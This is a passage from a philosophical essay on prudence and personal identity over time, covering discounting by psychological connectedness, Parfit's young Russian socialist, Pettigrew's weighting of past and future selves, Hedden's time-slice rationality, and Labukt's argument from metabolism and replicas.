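| Period 1 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | pays 0.1 to swap back |

He finishes with the 9 units he had at the start, but he has paid a fee in each of two periods. He has gained nothing in any period, so at either time of choice he would rank this result below doing nothing.

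His preference reverses because his weights decline unevenly. At the start, a delay from period 1 to period 2 reduces a benefit's value by a fifth, since 0.4 is four-fifths of 0.5. When period 1 arrives, the same delay reduces it by half. If his weights were 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the delay would always reduce the value by a fifth. He would value the two benefits at 7.2 and 7.68 at the start, and at 9 and 9.6 in period 1, so he would pay for the first swap and refuse the second. At any constant rate, each period of delay multiplies a benefit's value by the same number, *d*. He would compare 9*d* with 12*d*² at the start, and 9 with 12*d* in period 1. The second pair is the first divided by *d*, so the order can't change. Economists call this exponential discounting, and Robert Strotz argued in 1955 that no other kind avoids such reversals. It is a weak standard of prudence because, as Callender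 points out, an exponential discounter can care about almost nothing but the present moment.

Ahmed argues that connectedness will not decline at a constant rate, because some connections fade faster than others. He compares a person to a lump of polonium and uranium. The polonium decays quickly, so what remains is mostly uranium and decays slowly. A person likewise forgets most of what she saw on Tuesday within days but keeps her character for years. In Ahmed's deliberately unrealistic example, half of someone's connections are memories, of which half disappear each day, and the rest are character traits, of which a fifth disappear each day. The proportion that remains after T days is

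$$C(T) = 0.5 \times 0.5^{T} + 0.5 \times 0.8^{T}$$

Her connectedness to her present self is 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and about 0.32 after three. If her concern follows these figures, a benefit keeps 68% of its value when it is delayed from the first day to the second, and 72% when it is delayed from the second to the third. By tomorrow she will also have new memories that will soon fade, so her concern for the days ahead will again fall steeply at first. Giving some weight to continuity as well as connectedness doesn't help. Continuity lasts as long as she does, so it works like a connection that never fades, and the rate of decline still varies.

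Parfit's suggestion that connections barely weaken in the first few years gives a curve of the opposite shape, but a person who discounts this way can still pay for a swap and then pay to undo it. Suppose a man gives a weight of 1 to the current period, 1 to the next and 0.5 to the one after. In period 0, he will pay to exchange 12 units due in period 2 for 9 in period 1, because the 12 count as only 6. In period 1, both periods have a weight of 1, so he will pay to change back.

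### Seeing the second offer coming

A young man who foresees the second swap can avoid paying the dealer in the table. He knows that if he takes the 12 units he will later exchange them for the 9, which would leave him with what he has now, minus two fees. He therefore refuses the first swap, and in period 1 he has nothing to swap back. His uneven weights still put him at a disadvantage, because he would now like to have the 12 units but can't trust himself to keep them.

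Ahmed nevertheless says that foresight makes no difference, and in his own example it doesn't. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she will value it at only 0.2. On Monday she can give up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday she can give up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. If she accepts both offers, she gets 50 on each day instead of 60.

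The Tuesday offer will come whatever she does on Monday, and she knows that she will accept it. On Monday she is therefore choosing between 50 units on each day, if she takes the first offer, and 70 on Wednesday with 20 on Thursday, if she refuses it. By Monday's weights, the first outcome is worth 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90 and the second 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86. So she takes the first offer even though she foresees the second trade. Foresight protects an agent only when she can avoid the second trade by refusing the first.

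Both examples assume that the agent's pattern of weights stays the same as time passes. If the young man valued the next period at 0.8 when he reached period 1, he would keep the 12 units. Ahmed objects that the young man would then be more patient just because he had lived longer, and that this is no reason to care more about next week. Podgorski reports Richard Pettigrew's answer that a person may be more closely connected across some days than others. His discount will then change from day to day even though he doesn't care about the date itself. This is true, but for him to escape every dealer, his connections would have to change by exactly the right amount, and nothing about memory or character ensures that they will.

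Philosophers also disagree about whether being exploitable is irrational. Podgorski describes an objection from Isaac Levi and Hedden, who note that the young man never controls both swaps at once. If he did, he would accept the first and refuse the second. At each time he makes the choice he then thinks best, and on Hedden's view rationality can't require more than that. Podgorski looks for a fault in the young man's present attitudes instead. Perhaps people who discount in a certain way now must in some sense endorse discounting that way later, and it is irrational for them to endorse a pattern that would make them exploitable. But Podgorski admits that the right sense of "endorse" is hard to find. The young man doesn't *want* to be so impatient in period 1, since he would then lose the 12 units.

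Ahmed's argument doesn't show that we must care equally about all our future selves, because someone who discounts at a constant rate cares less about later selves and still loses nothing to the dealer. It does make Parfit's justification for discounting harder to use, since weakening connections between selves will rarely support a constant rate. But a man of twenty-five who must decide only once whether to pay into a pension faces no series of offers, so the risk of exploitation gives him no reason to choose either way.

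### Experiments on felt connectedness

Psychologists have asked whether people actually discount in this way. In the first of five studies in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) approached 141 university students a week or two before they graduated. Some read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that identity stays fixed. All then made eight choices between a $120 gift certificate in a week and one worth $120 to $240 in a year. One participant, picked by lottery, would receive a certificate they had chosen. On average, the students who had read about change wanted an extra $67 to wait a year, and the others wanted $51.

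People who expect to change might be impatient only because they don't know what they will want. To test this, Bartels and Urminsky gave similar passages to 118 young adults and let some of them wait to choose a shop until the certificate became usable. Having this option made people more patient, but those who had read about an unstable identity were still less patient than the rest, whether or not they had to choose in advance.

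In another study, 97 undergraduates read the same neutral passage and then judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay stable for a year. Those asked about ten reasons, the harder task, felt less connected to themselves in a year's time. They also chose to buy a laptop 1.8 months earlier, although its price would fall from $2,000 to $1,000 over the year, and they valued money a year away at 48% of money today, compared with 65% in the other group. An online study of 71 adults found a similar difference for a one-year delay but no significant difference for a month. Bartels and Urminsky also measured connectedness without trying to change it. Among 57 students, it correlated at 0.29 with their patience three weeks later.

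*Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, by Urminsky and Bartels, reviews related findings. Bartels and Rips found that felt connectedness dropped more between the present and a future date than between two future dates equally far apart, and that people's discounting followed the same pattern. Ahmed's polonium and uranium curve has this shape. Other researchers found that people who felt more connected to their future selves had saved more, and Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols found that such people gave less to charity.

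The samples in the 2011 studies were small, and most of the main results only just reached the usual level of statistical significance. Shane Frederick had earlier found no correlation between connectedness and discounting. A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reports success in ten of eleven experiments that tried to strengthen people's connection to the future. But the eleven include some of Bartels and Urminsky's own, and others used different methods, such as showing people who wanted to lose weight a slimmer version of themselves in virtual reality.

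The evidence on spending is weaker still. Bartels and Urminsky reported in 2015 that people who feel more connected to their future selves spend less, but only when they are thinking about what else the money could buy. Chandler and Kline Struhl tried to replicate this in 2026. According to *To Know and to Care*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, people again bought less when the alternatives were obvious, but how connected they felt made no difference.

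Even a large and reliable effect wouldn't show that the young man's discount is rational. Sidgwick could accept every result and say that the experiments had found a common mistake. Bartels and Urminsky call their claims "strictly descriptive", and add that impatience of this kind might be justified if people's beliefs about their future selves were accurate. In the laptop study, some people's beliefs probably weren't accurate. Asking students to imagine ten reasons rather than two affected their choices, though it has no bearing on how much they will change in the next year.

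The delays were also much shorter than those that interested Parfit, who thought that connections might hardly weaken in five years. Even the graduating students who had read that identity stays fixed wanted $51 on top of $120, about 43% more, to wait one year. Weak connections are unlikely to justify that much impatience, or even to explain most of it.

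## The young radical who will grow conservative: must one's choices fit together over time?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse her consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me," and wants her to think of him as someone else if he loses them. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

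The young spender harmed his older self by leaving him poor, whereas the Russian and his older self want opposite things done with the same land, and each thinks the other is mistaken. Should the young Russian give any weight now to values he rejects but will later hold? And if he acts on one set of values at twenty and the opposite set at sixty, so that his choices undo one another, has he been irrational?

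### The wife's promise

Parfit thinks the wife can reasonably refuse. Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, whatever the promise says. Similarly, a general who tells his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order can still order them to retreat. We make an exception when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked us to keep from him. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. His wife can believe he cannot release her only if she believes that, in some sense, she made her promise to someone else. Parfit finds this belief natural, because she loves the young man she married, and her commitment to him is like a promise to a dead man to help his children.

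In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that Parfit applies the idea of successive selves to only one part of the story. Parfit also suggests that a person's promises can bind only his present self. If the older man is a different self, Beck argues, the young man had no right to sign away land that the older man would inherit. The wife has changed over those twenty years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that if her husband's loss of ideals is like a death, she is now his widow, and a document that requires his wife's consent does not require hers.

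A defender of Parfit could reply that the law gives the land to the person, not to any one self, so the young man may dispose of it. But then the older man has an equally good claim, and the young man gets his way only because he acts first. Whether he should take the older man's values into account therefore becomes a more pressing question.

### Averaging over one's selves

Pettigrew (2018) gives a modern version of the case in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his pension payments to effective charities after he retires, and he can't reverse the decision once he has opted in. He would like to opt in now, but he expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

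Pettigrew thinks Fernando should decide as if he were acting for a group whose members are his past, present and future selves. He should use his present beliefs about what will happen, but the value of each outcome should be a weighted average of the values that his different selves give it:

$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i \cdot U_i(o)$$

Here U_i(o) is the value that self *i* puts on outcome *o*, and w_i is the weight of that self, with no weight negative and all the weights adding up to 1. Fernando should maximise expected utility with U as his utility function. Pettigrew averages values but not beliefs because all the members of a group want its beliefs to be accurate. They have no complaint if the person deciding for them relies on her own best-informed estimate of the facts, but they can object if she considers only her own values.

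Suppose giving the land away is worth 10 to the young Russian and 0 to his older self, while keeping it is worth 0 to the young man and 8 to his older self.

| | Young self | Older self | Average with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Average with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Keep | 0 | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

He should give the land away with the first pair of weights and keep it with the second. The answer changes when the young self's weight falls below 4/9, or about 0.44.

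These figures apply only if he is certain to change. If he remains a socialist, his older self will also value giving at 10 and keeping at 0. Let *q* be the probability that he changes. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, giving has an expected value of 10 − 6*q* and keeping has one of 4.8*q*. He should therefore give the land away unless he is more than about 93% sure that he will lose his ideals. Even a young man who gives most of the weight to his older self may have good reason to sign the document.

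The result of the averaging depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality imposes few limits on them. He thinks it doesn't require equal weights, because that would force some people to make decisions they felt alienated from. If the Russian gives all the weight to his present self, he follows the simple version of the present-aim theory. If he gives equal weight to his present and future selves, he comes close to the version of the self-interest theory that equates a good life with the fulfilment of desires. So the averaging rule doesn't settle the dispute between those theories, though it allows positions in between.

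Pettigrew also suggests some ways people might choose their weights. We might give more weight to selves who share our memories and beliefs, to selves who share our values, or to earlier selves whose sacrifices now benefit us. For the Russian, the appeal to shared values is suspiciously convenient, because the more strongly his older self would object to the gift, the less the objection would count.

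The problem is harder when the choice itself changes the person's values. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. Joining the police would make her value conformity more and police work at 10, while conservation work would leave her values unchanged. If her present self has weight *w* and her future self has weight 1 − *w*, police work scores 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and conservation work scores 5, so she should join the police if *w* is less than 5/7. The rule can therefore favour a job partly because the job would make her like it. Broome, who separates the cause of a preference from its object, would not count this in the job's favour. The Russian doesn't face this problem, because he expects his values to change whatever he does with the land.

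### One scale for two selves

The comparison between 10 and 8 makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale. If we doubled the older man's figures, keeping the land would be worth 16 to him. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, keeping would then score 6.4 against 6 for giving, so the young man should keep the land. As with the saver, we can't use Savage's theorem to determine which figures are right.

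Pettigrew considers several ways to put different selves' values on a common scale. One is to give each self's worst possible outcome a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. But then a man could raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse torture, because that torture would become his new zero and every other outcome would move up the scale. The economist John Harsanyi suggested using the preferences we have when we imagine ourselves in other people's positions. The young Russian would ask whether he would rather be himself with the land given away or his older self with the land still in the family. To answer, he would have to understand what it is like to be a conservative landowner. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't have this kind of understanding before certain major changes, such as becoming a parent.

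Looking instead for things whose value hasn't changed can give us a common unit for both selves, but it doesn't tell us where to put the zero. A new police officer may say that she likes chocolate ice cream just as much as before. But the outcomes in a decision must include everything she cares about, so any outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream also specifies her job, which she now values differently. Only the value that the ice cream adds has stayed the same, not the value of the whole outcome.

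Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences. Suppose the young Russian values giving the land away at 10, keeping it at 0 and selling it to a brutal landlord at −8. He might judge that his liking for keeping the land will rise by as much as he now prefers keeping it to selling it, which is 8, so keeping it will be worth 8 to the older man. He might also judge that his liking for giving it away will fall by as much as he now prefers giving it away to keeping it, which is 10, so giving it away will be worth 0 to the older man. Two such judgements fix both the unit and the zero of the older man's scale. Pettigrew thinks we can reasonably expect people to make them. The older man probably could, because he can remember how he used to feel, but the young man has to make the decision and can only guess.

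Even with a common scale, the result can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and she is 75% sure that it is the biography. Noni's values and probabilities are the other way round. For each of them, going has an expected value of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, and staying at home has a value of 0. If we average the values they give to "seeing *Washington*", they should go. But whichever film it is, one of them will value it at 3 and the other at −5, which averages to −1, so they should stay at home. A single person's selves can produce the same conflict if their beliefs and values change together. Pettigrew answers that we must describe the outcomes finely enough to include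 everything that any of the selves will ever care about. An ordinary expected utility calculation doesn't need this rule, because the value of a broad outcome is already the average of the values of its more specific versions, weighted by their probabilities.

### Giving weight to values one rejects

Parfit would object to counting the older man's values at all. He discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If the young man gives both sets of values equal weight, he treats his ideals as if they were tastes, such as a preference for coffee that may change to one for tea. Parfit thinks this is indefensible for anyone who believes that ideals can be better or worse justified. I can say that I used to believe something false, or that I may do so in the future, but I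 can't sincerely say that something is true and that I don't believe it. In the same way, the young Russian has to rely on the values that now seem right to him.

It makes little difference if the young radical expects to grow wiser. If he can predict a particular change in his values and thinks it will be an improvement, he has in effect already changed his mind. If he thinks it will be a corruption, he has no reason to defer to it. Parfit points out that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works.

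The young man might still wonder whether it is arrogant to assume that he is right at twenty and will be wrong at fifty. Parfit takes this doubt seriously, but argues that if the young man should give weight to the views of the conservative he will become because those views may be right, he should give just as much weight to the views of a conservative neighbour who is equally likely to be right.

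Pettigrew can reply that ideals aren't like beliefs, since he finds it implausible that there is a single correct set of values for everyone. The young man then can't ignore his older self's values as errors. That still doesn't explain why those values should count for more than the neighbour's. Pettigrew would have to say that the young man is more closely connected to his older self. But the connection most relevant to the land is the one he expects to lose.

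As with the young spender, the need for food and warmth is separate from ideals. The young man could keep enough land to live on and give away the rest, while giving no weight to his older self's opinion that the peasants should have nothing.

### Two donations that cancel out

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, changes the case so that both selves get to act. A twenty-year-old radical will inherit $100,000 at sixty, by which time he will be equally committed to the right. He can now sign a binding contract that will send $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes. At sixty, he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes, whether or not he signed the contract. If he makes both donations, their effects will cancel out and the money will be gone. Hedden specifies only the order of the man's preferences at each age, but these numbers fit it:

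| | No donation to the right at sixty | Donation to the right at sixty |
|---|---|---|
| No contract at twenty | young self 2, older self 2 | young self 0, older self 3 |
| Contract at twenty | young self 3, older self 0 | young self 1, older self 1 |

By his own standards, the young man does better if he signs, whatever the older man will do. He gets 3 rather than 2 if the older man doesn't donate, and 1 rather than 0 if he does. The older man likewise does better by his own standards if he donates, whatever the young man did. If each acts on his own values, both end up with 1, although both would have preferred to make no donations and get 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma between two stages of one man's life. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party makes the choice that is better for him whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

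Pettigrew's rule can prevent this waste. Each donation raises the value of the outcome by 1 for the self who makes it and lowers it by 2 for the other self. If each self gives more than a third of the weight to the other's values, neither will donate. But the older man must then give weight to values he has abandoned. If the young man gives both selves' values equal weight while the older man considers only his present values, the young man won't sign, the older man will donate, and the young man will get the outcome he likes least.

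Many people doubt that past values should count. Richard Brandt said it would be strange for someone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He then lost the desire without coming to think poetry less worthwhile. If all his desires counted equally no matter when he had them, he would still have had a strong reason to write poems, which he thought most of us would find hard to believe.

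Pettigrew rejects the view that past values never count, but he is careful about which examples he uses to support this. In one example, Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed, he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's past values are probably also his present ones, and that fear is tempting him to act against them. If Bill should refuse the priest, his present values may be enough to explain why. A better case is one in which an earlier self made a sacrifice that benefits the present self. If the young radical had lived frugally for years to protect his inheritance, the sixty-year-old might owe him something. Pettigrew regards such a debt as closer to a moral requirement than a rational one.

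### Rational at twenty and rational at sixty

Hedden thinks the man may have been perfectly rational throughout, even if he makes both donations and never considers his other self's values. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends the view from his book as it applies to belief, that a person's earlier and later selves count no differently from other people. A man's past can still indirectly affect what he ought to think, for example through what he remembers. The sixty-year-old can learn from his earlier arguments for socialism, but they have no more authority than a neighbour's.

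Hedden supports this view partly with a puzzle case about personal identity. A teletransporter in New York scans and destroys the body of a woman called Pre, and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Many philosophers accept a rule called conditionalization, by which a person who learns something should become as confident of a claim as she previously was on the supposition that what she has learned was true. If Pre was 70% confident of a warm day supposing that the sky was clear, and she then learns only that the sky is clear, she should become 70% confident of a warm day. Now suppose Lefty steps out and sees a clear sky. The rule applies to her only if she is Pre, and philosophers disagree about whether she is. But Lefty can decide whether the day will be warm without settling that dispute, because she needs only her present evidence, which includes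 whatever she remembers of the weather in Los Angeles.

A defender of the rule could replace identity with psychological continuity, which both duplicates have with Pre. Hedden replies that psychological continuity comes in degrees, and it is hard to see how to build those degrees into a precise rule. He also asks why Lefty's continuity with an earlier person should affect what she ought to believe about the weather, since it is not evidence about the weather.

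Hedden's other reason is that being rational means believing and acting sensibly given one's perspective on the world, and that a person's perspective consists of his present mental states. A past opinion that no longer affects his mind doesn't make his beliefs irrational, just as an undetected fault in his eyesight doesn't.

### Fickle Frank and the physicists

This view seems to conflict with how we judge people who keep changing their minds. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who believes in the many-universe interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, the Copenhagen interpretation by mid-morning, the de Broglie–Bohm theory at lunch and yet another view by teatime, though he has learned nothing new all day. Physicists at a conference hold at least a dozen different views. We think that Frank is irrational and that the physicists may all be rational. This suggests that a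 person must agree with himself over time in a way that he needn't agree with his colleagues.

Hedden denies this. He says the physicists can rationally disagree only because they have different evidence. Frank has the same evidence all day, so if only one set of beliefs is rational on that evidence, he must be irrational for most of the day. We can say so without comparing his beliefs at different times.

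This explanation depends on the controversial principle that any body of evidence makes only one set of beliefs rational. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that it also needs an account of what counts as evidence, which is hard to provide. If Frank's evidence includes his beliefs, it changes every time he changes his mind. If it consists only of his present sensory experiences, it is too limited to support any interpretation of quantum mechanics.

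The explanation is even less promising for desires. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a student, Capricious Carrie, who keeps changing her mind about what to study and so never finishes her degree. On Tuesday she wants to study philosophy, which is a perfectly good way to get a degree, as are the subjects she wants to study on other days. The reviewer suggests that Hedden could accept that Carrie is rational but say that she lacks decisiveness.

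Hedden has another reply if Carrie knows that she tends to change her mind. She can then foresee on Tuesday that she will abandon philosophy on Wednesday, so she is making a mistake when she enrolls in it, because enrolling is a poor way to get the degree she wants. But this reply doesn't apply to the Russian, who changes his mind once in forty years and takes effective steps both before and after the change.

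### Can a sequence of acts be irrational?

Hedden's paper on Frank and Lefty is about belief. He has a separate argument about action, based on what counts as an option. Suppose a hiker at a raging creek could wade across but seriously doubts it, so she looks for another crossing. She isn't irrational, although wading would have been best. Hedden concludes that a person's options must be things she can do and believes she can do, and that two people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He argues that only the decisions a person can make at the present moment meet all these conditions. A pair of donations forty years apart is therefore not an option, and it makes no sense to call the pair irrational. We can only ask whether each decision was rational when the man made it.

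Whether his choices were sensible depends on what he believed at twenty. If he knew then that he could bind himself never to support the right, he made a mistake by signing the contract without doing so. But both of his decisions could have been sensible if he resolved never to support the right and wrongly expected to keep that resolution, or if he thought that nothing he decided at twenty would affect what he did at sixty. Parfit's Russian can bind himself, and does, because he has a legal document and a wife who keeps her promises.

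Preferences like these are usually criticized for making a person exploitable, as Ahmed argued about the connectedness discount. Hedden replies that a predictable loss doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are irrational. In one of his examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to you one at a time. You will go to Hell if you eat infinitely many and to Heaven if you eat finitely many. You want above all to go to Heaven, and then to eat as much apple as you can. No single slice can make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so it is always better to eat the next one, and you end up in Hell. Few philosophers conclude that there is something wrong with wanting Heaven first and apple second. Hedden does accept that some exploitable preferences are irrational, such as preferring apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple.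 But he suggests that they are irrational because one can't have more reason to want each of the three than the next, whether or not anybody exploits the person.

When two prisoners betray each other, we don't usually say that the pair has acted irrationally, and Hedden thinks we should treat the radical's two stages the same way. A self-interest theorist will object that the prisoners are two people with two lives, whereas one man has spent $100,000 on nothing. But she must say which decision was the mistake. If she says he should have considered his whole life at both ages, she is relying on the self-interest theory, so the bad result is not an independent argument for that theory.

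### Reasoning takes time

Podgorski accepts, for the sake of argument, that a person's present mental states settle what he ought to believe at that moment, but denies that this covers everything rationality requires. Something can happen over a period without happening at any single instant. Zeno missed this when he argued that an arrow never moves because at each instant it occupies only one place. Similarly, people can disobey a policeman's order "Don't move!" only over a period of time. Podgorski thinks some requirements of rationality are like that order, because they apply to processes such as reasoning.

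In one of his examples, his friend Minnie has promised to come to his party. She is a compulsive liar, so her promises are normally good evidence that she won't do what she says. But she superstitiously keeps any promise she makes on the thirteenth of the month, and today is the thirteenth. He knows all this and begins to form a belief about whether she will come, which takes a moment. Just as he finishes, he forgets the date. His evidence at that instant suggests that she won't come, but it would have been absurd to reason towards that conclusion while he still knew the date.

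Podgorski also imagines lightning striking two people. It interrupts the first halfway through a piece of reasoning and makes her forget her evidence. It puts the brain of the second in exactly the state it would be in if she had done the first half herself, and she then finishes the reasoning. Together they go through the same mental states as someone who reasons normally from start to finish. But neither has formed a belief in response to evidence, and Podgorski thinks this makes a difference to rationality. This also answers Hedden's question about why psychological links between stages should matter. They matter because reasoning consists of causal links between mental states, whether or not the stages belong to the same person.

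This is a good defence of requirements that apply over time, but it doesn't show that the radical is irrational if he cancels his own donation. His decisions at twenty and at sixty come from separate pieces of reasoning, and each may be faultless. Podgorski's approach is more useful for judging the years in between. If he gave up socialism because he had thought hard about the arguments, his change of mind was rational, but it probably wasn't if he gave it up because inheriting an estate made the arguments unpleasant to think about, even if each of his opinions fitted the evidence he remembered at the time.

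### Why undoing one's choices looks foolish

If Hedden is right, it is strange that we find some sequences of choices so foolish. His thesis describes someone who can win either a scuba trip or a safari. She has no preference between them, and an extra $50 wouldn't give her one. She puts $50 in the box with the scuba ticket, then takes the box with the safari ticket. Neither choice goes against her preferences, but she could have had both the safari and the $50. Sarah Moss, whom Podgorski names as sympathetic to Hedden's project, has also written about how to act when it is indeterminate what one should do.

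Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, adapts this case to explain our reaction. A game-show contestant slightly prefers a beach holiday to a skiing holiday, so she puts a $50 voucher in the beach box. A moment later, she prefers skiing and takes the other box, losing the voucher. She seems irrational. In a second show, she doesn't know which box holds which prize. She puts the voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of holding the prize she wants, learns that the prize is in the other box, and takes that one. She loses the same $50 but doesn't seem irrational.

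According to Doody, we all want to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves, because we depend on other people's cooperation and they prefer partners who are predictable and don't lose bets. The first contestant could have taken the beach holiday and the voucher, and nobody would have known she had changed her mind. In the second show, the audience knows the odds and sees the outcome, so the contestant can't hide her bad luck. The first contestant therefore neglected something she cared about at the time of choice. On this account, she broke only the ordinary requirement to do what best serves her present aims, and there need be no further requirement that her choices fit together.

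At sixty, the former radical has the same desire for a good story, but he also has strong political convictions. He could refuse to donate to the right so that his life looks consistent, though he would then let down a cause he believes in. He might also prefer the story of a man who learned from his mistakes. Whether he should donate depends on how much his convictions and each of these stories matter to him now.

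Doody's account has more difficulty with people with no audience. If a castaway paid a machine a coin to swap her banana for an apple, and then another coin to swap back, she would look foolish too. Doody can answer that living with other people has made the desire for a good story so habitual that she would still have it on her island. For creatures that had never lived with others, he has to say that we shouldn't fully trust our sense that they are being irrational.

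## A replica made of new matter: self-interest if nobody survives

Between the ages of twenty and sixty, Hedden's radical changed his political convictions, and nearly all the matter in his brain was replaced. Philosophers have paid much less attention to the second change. Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, argues that this loss of matter may leave a person with hardly any self-interested reason to care what happens to him a year from now.

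A self-interested reason, as Labukt uses the idea, is a special reason to promote one's own well-being. It is separate from the reasons we have to help people in general, or our children and friends in particular. His argument begins with a replica, which is a perfect copy of a person made from scratch out of new matter:

1. Replication undermines self-interested reasons, so the original has little or no such reason to care about the replica.
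2. If replication undermines them, so does replacing all the molecules in a body one at a time within a tenth of a second.
3. If that undermines them, so does replacing most of the molecules equally fast.
4. If that undermines them, so does ordinary metabolism.

Ordinary metabolism therefore undermines self-interested reasons. Labukt doesn't say whether a person stops existing once metabolism has replaced most of her matter. She may still exist but have lost what gave her earlier self a reason to care about her.

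### The demon's offers

Parfit thinks that if a teletransporter destroys a traveller's body and creates a replica of her, she should care about the replica as much as she would have cared about herself. Labukt suspects that we find this easy to accept because the original is no longer there to compete with the replica, and he describes a case in which the original is still there.

Suppose a truthful demon tells you that tomorrow he will scan you without harming you and assemble a replica on Mars. He will make one of the two as happy as possible and the other as miserable as possible, and he lets you choose which. You will then forget the conversation. If you had as much self-interested reason to care about the replica as about the original, you might as well toss a coin. Labukt finds this hard to believe, and most people would surely choose the happy life for the original.

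Robert Nozick's view allows for that choice. He thinks a person should care fully about her "closest continuer", which is the original if it survives and the replica if it doesn't. Labukt replies by imagining another offer from the demon. This time the scan will kill the original in about a week, and the demon plans to torture the replica for a day in two weeks' time. He will torture the replica two days from now instead if he can also torture you for a couple of hours now. On Nozick's view, you have good reason to accept, because the original will still be alive in two days and so the replica's pain will matter less to you. But the replica suffers a day of torture either way, and Labukt thinks it would be absurd to accept.

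How much less the replica matters is harder to settle. Suppose the demon will either torture the replica for thirty days, or torture the original for a week and a stranger for the rest of the month. Labukt would choose the replica's thirty days. Someone who thinks replication removes only two-thirds of her self-interested reasons would count those thirty days as ten of her own, so she should choose the week of torture for herself. Labukt's argument can also start from this weaker claim, but its conclusion is then weaker.

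### From sudden to gradual replacement

To compare a replica with a body that changes piece by piece, Labukt imagines you lying under anaesthetic in bed A. Bed B holds a heap of organic matter, and a tank of acid stands beside it. In one procedure, surgeons scan you and push you into the acid, and within a tenth of a second a machine builds an exact copy of you in bed A from the heap. In the other, the machine takes a tenth of a second to replace your molecules one by one with exactly similar molecules from the heap, and drops the old ones into the acid. Either way, someone wakes up in bed A and has a happy life.

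Labukt can't see that it matters which procedure you have. Peter Unger is convinced that it does, because he thinks replication destroys all your self-interested reasons while the molecular swap leaves them intact. Labukt would choose the swap in case Unger is right, but without much hope. He argues against Unger that the two procedures lie on a scale. A machine could replace 99.9% of the body in one piece and the remaining 0.1% a moment later, or use pieces of any size in between. Unger must hold that beyond some point on this scale, a slightly larger piece makes an enormous difference.

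If replacing every molecule in a tenth of a second undermines self-interested reasons, replacing a random 99.9% of them must undermine those reasons nearly as much. Labukt prefers the rule that the reasons weaken in proportion to the matter lost, but he allows that there might be a threshold instead.

That leaves the difference in speed. Jeff McMahan thinks that slow replacement preserves the basis for self-concern and fast replacement doesn't, with a range of speeds in between where there is no definite answer. Labukt imagines an infection that speeds up the turnover of molecules in the brain. One form cuts their half-life to ten days and lasts twenty days, and the other cuts it to two days and lasts four. Both forms last two half-lives, so they leave a quarter of the original molecules. If you expect a long and happy life afterwards, it is hard to see why you should desperately hope for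 the slower form.

McMahan's own example also causes him some trouble. He suggests that if someone replaced 1% of a brain twice a day for fifty days, there would be no definite answer. But one study of human brain tissue found that proteins turn over at about 0.15% an hour, or 3.6% a day, which is faster than McMahan's 2%. He can reply that the size of the pieces also matters, and that metabolism replaces single molecules. He then has to explain why size matters, and Labukt's objection to Unger applies to him as well.

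### What metabolism would leave

A turnover of 0.15% an hour gives brain proteins a half-life of about twenty days. Some other molecules last longer, and Labukt estimates that the half-life of whatever matters for self-concern is at most a few months. If all these molecules had the same half-life *h*, and reasons weakened in proportion to the matter lost, the weight of a benefit or harm *t* days away would be

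$$w(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose a woman can have a tooth treated today, with 10 units of pain, or wait and suffer 30 units tomorrow. Even if the weight of future pain halves every twenty days, tomorrow's pain keeps 97% of its weight and counts as 29 units, so she should have the treatment. If the 30 units would come in a year and their weight halved every three months, they would count as less than 2, and she would have no self-interested reason to accept 10 units now. The saver's pension would be worthless to her in self-interested terms.

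If all the molecules in the brain had the same half-life, the weights would amount to discounting at a constant rate, which no dealer can exploit. But brain molecules have many different half-lives, so the weights would decline unevenly, and a dealer could exploit anyone who followed them. Ahmed argued the same about fading psychological connections.

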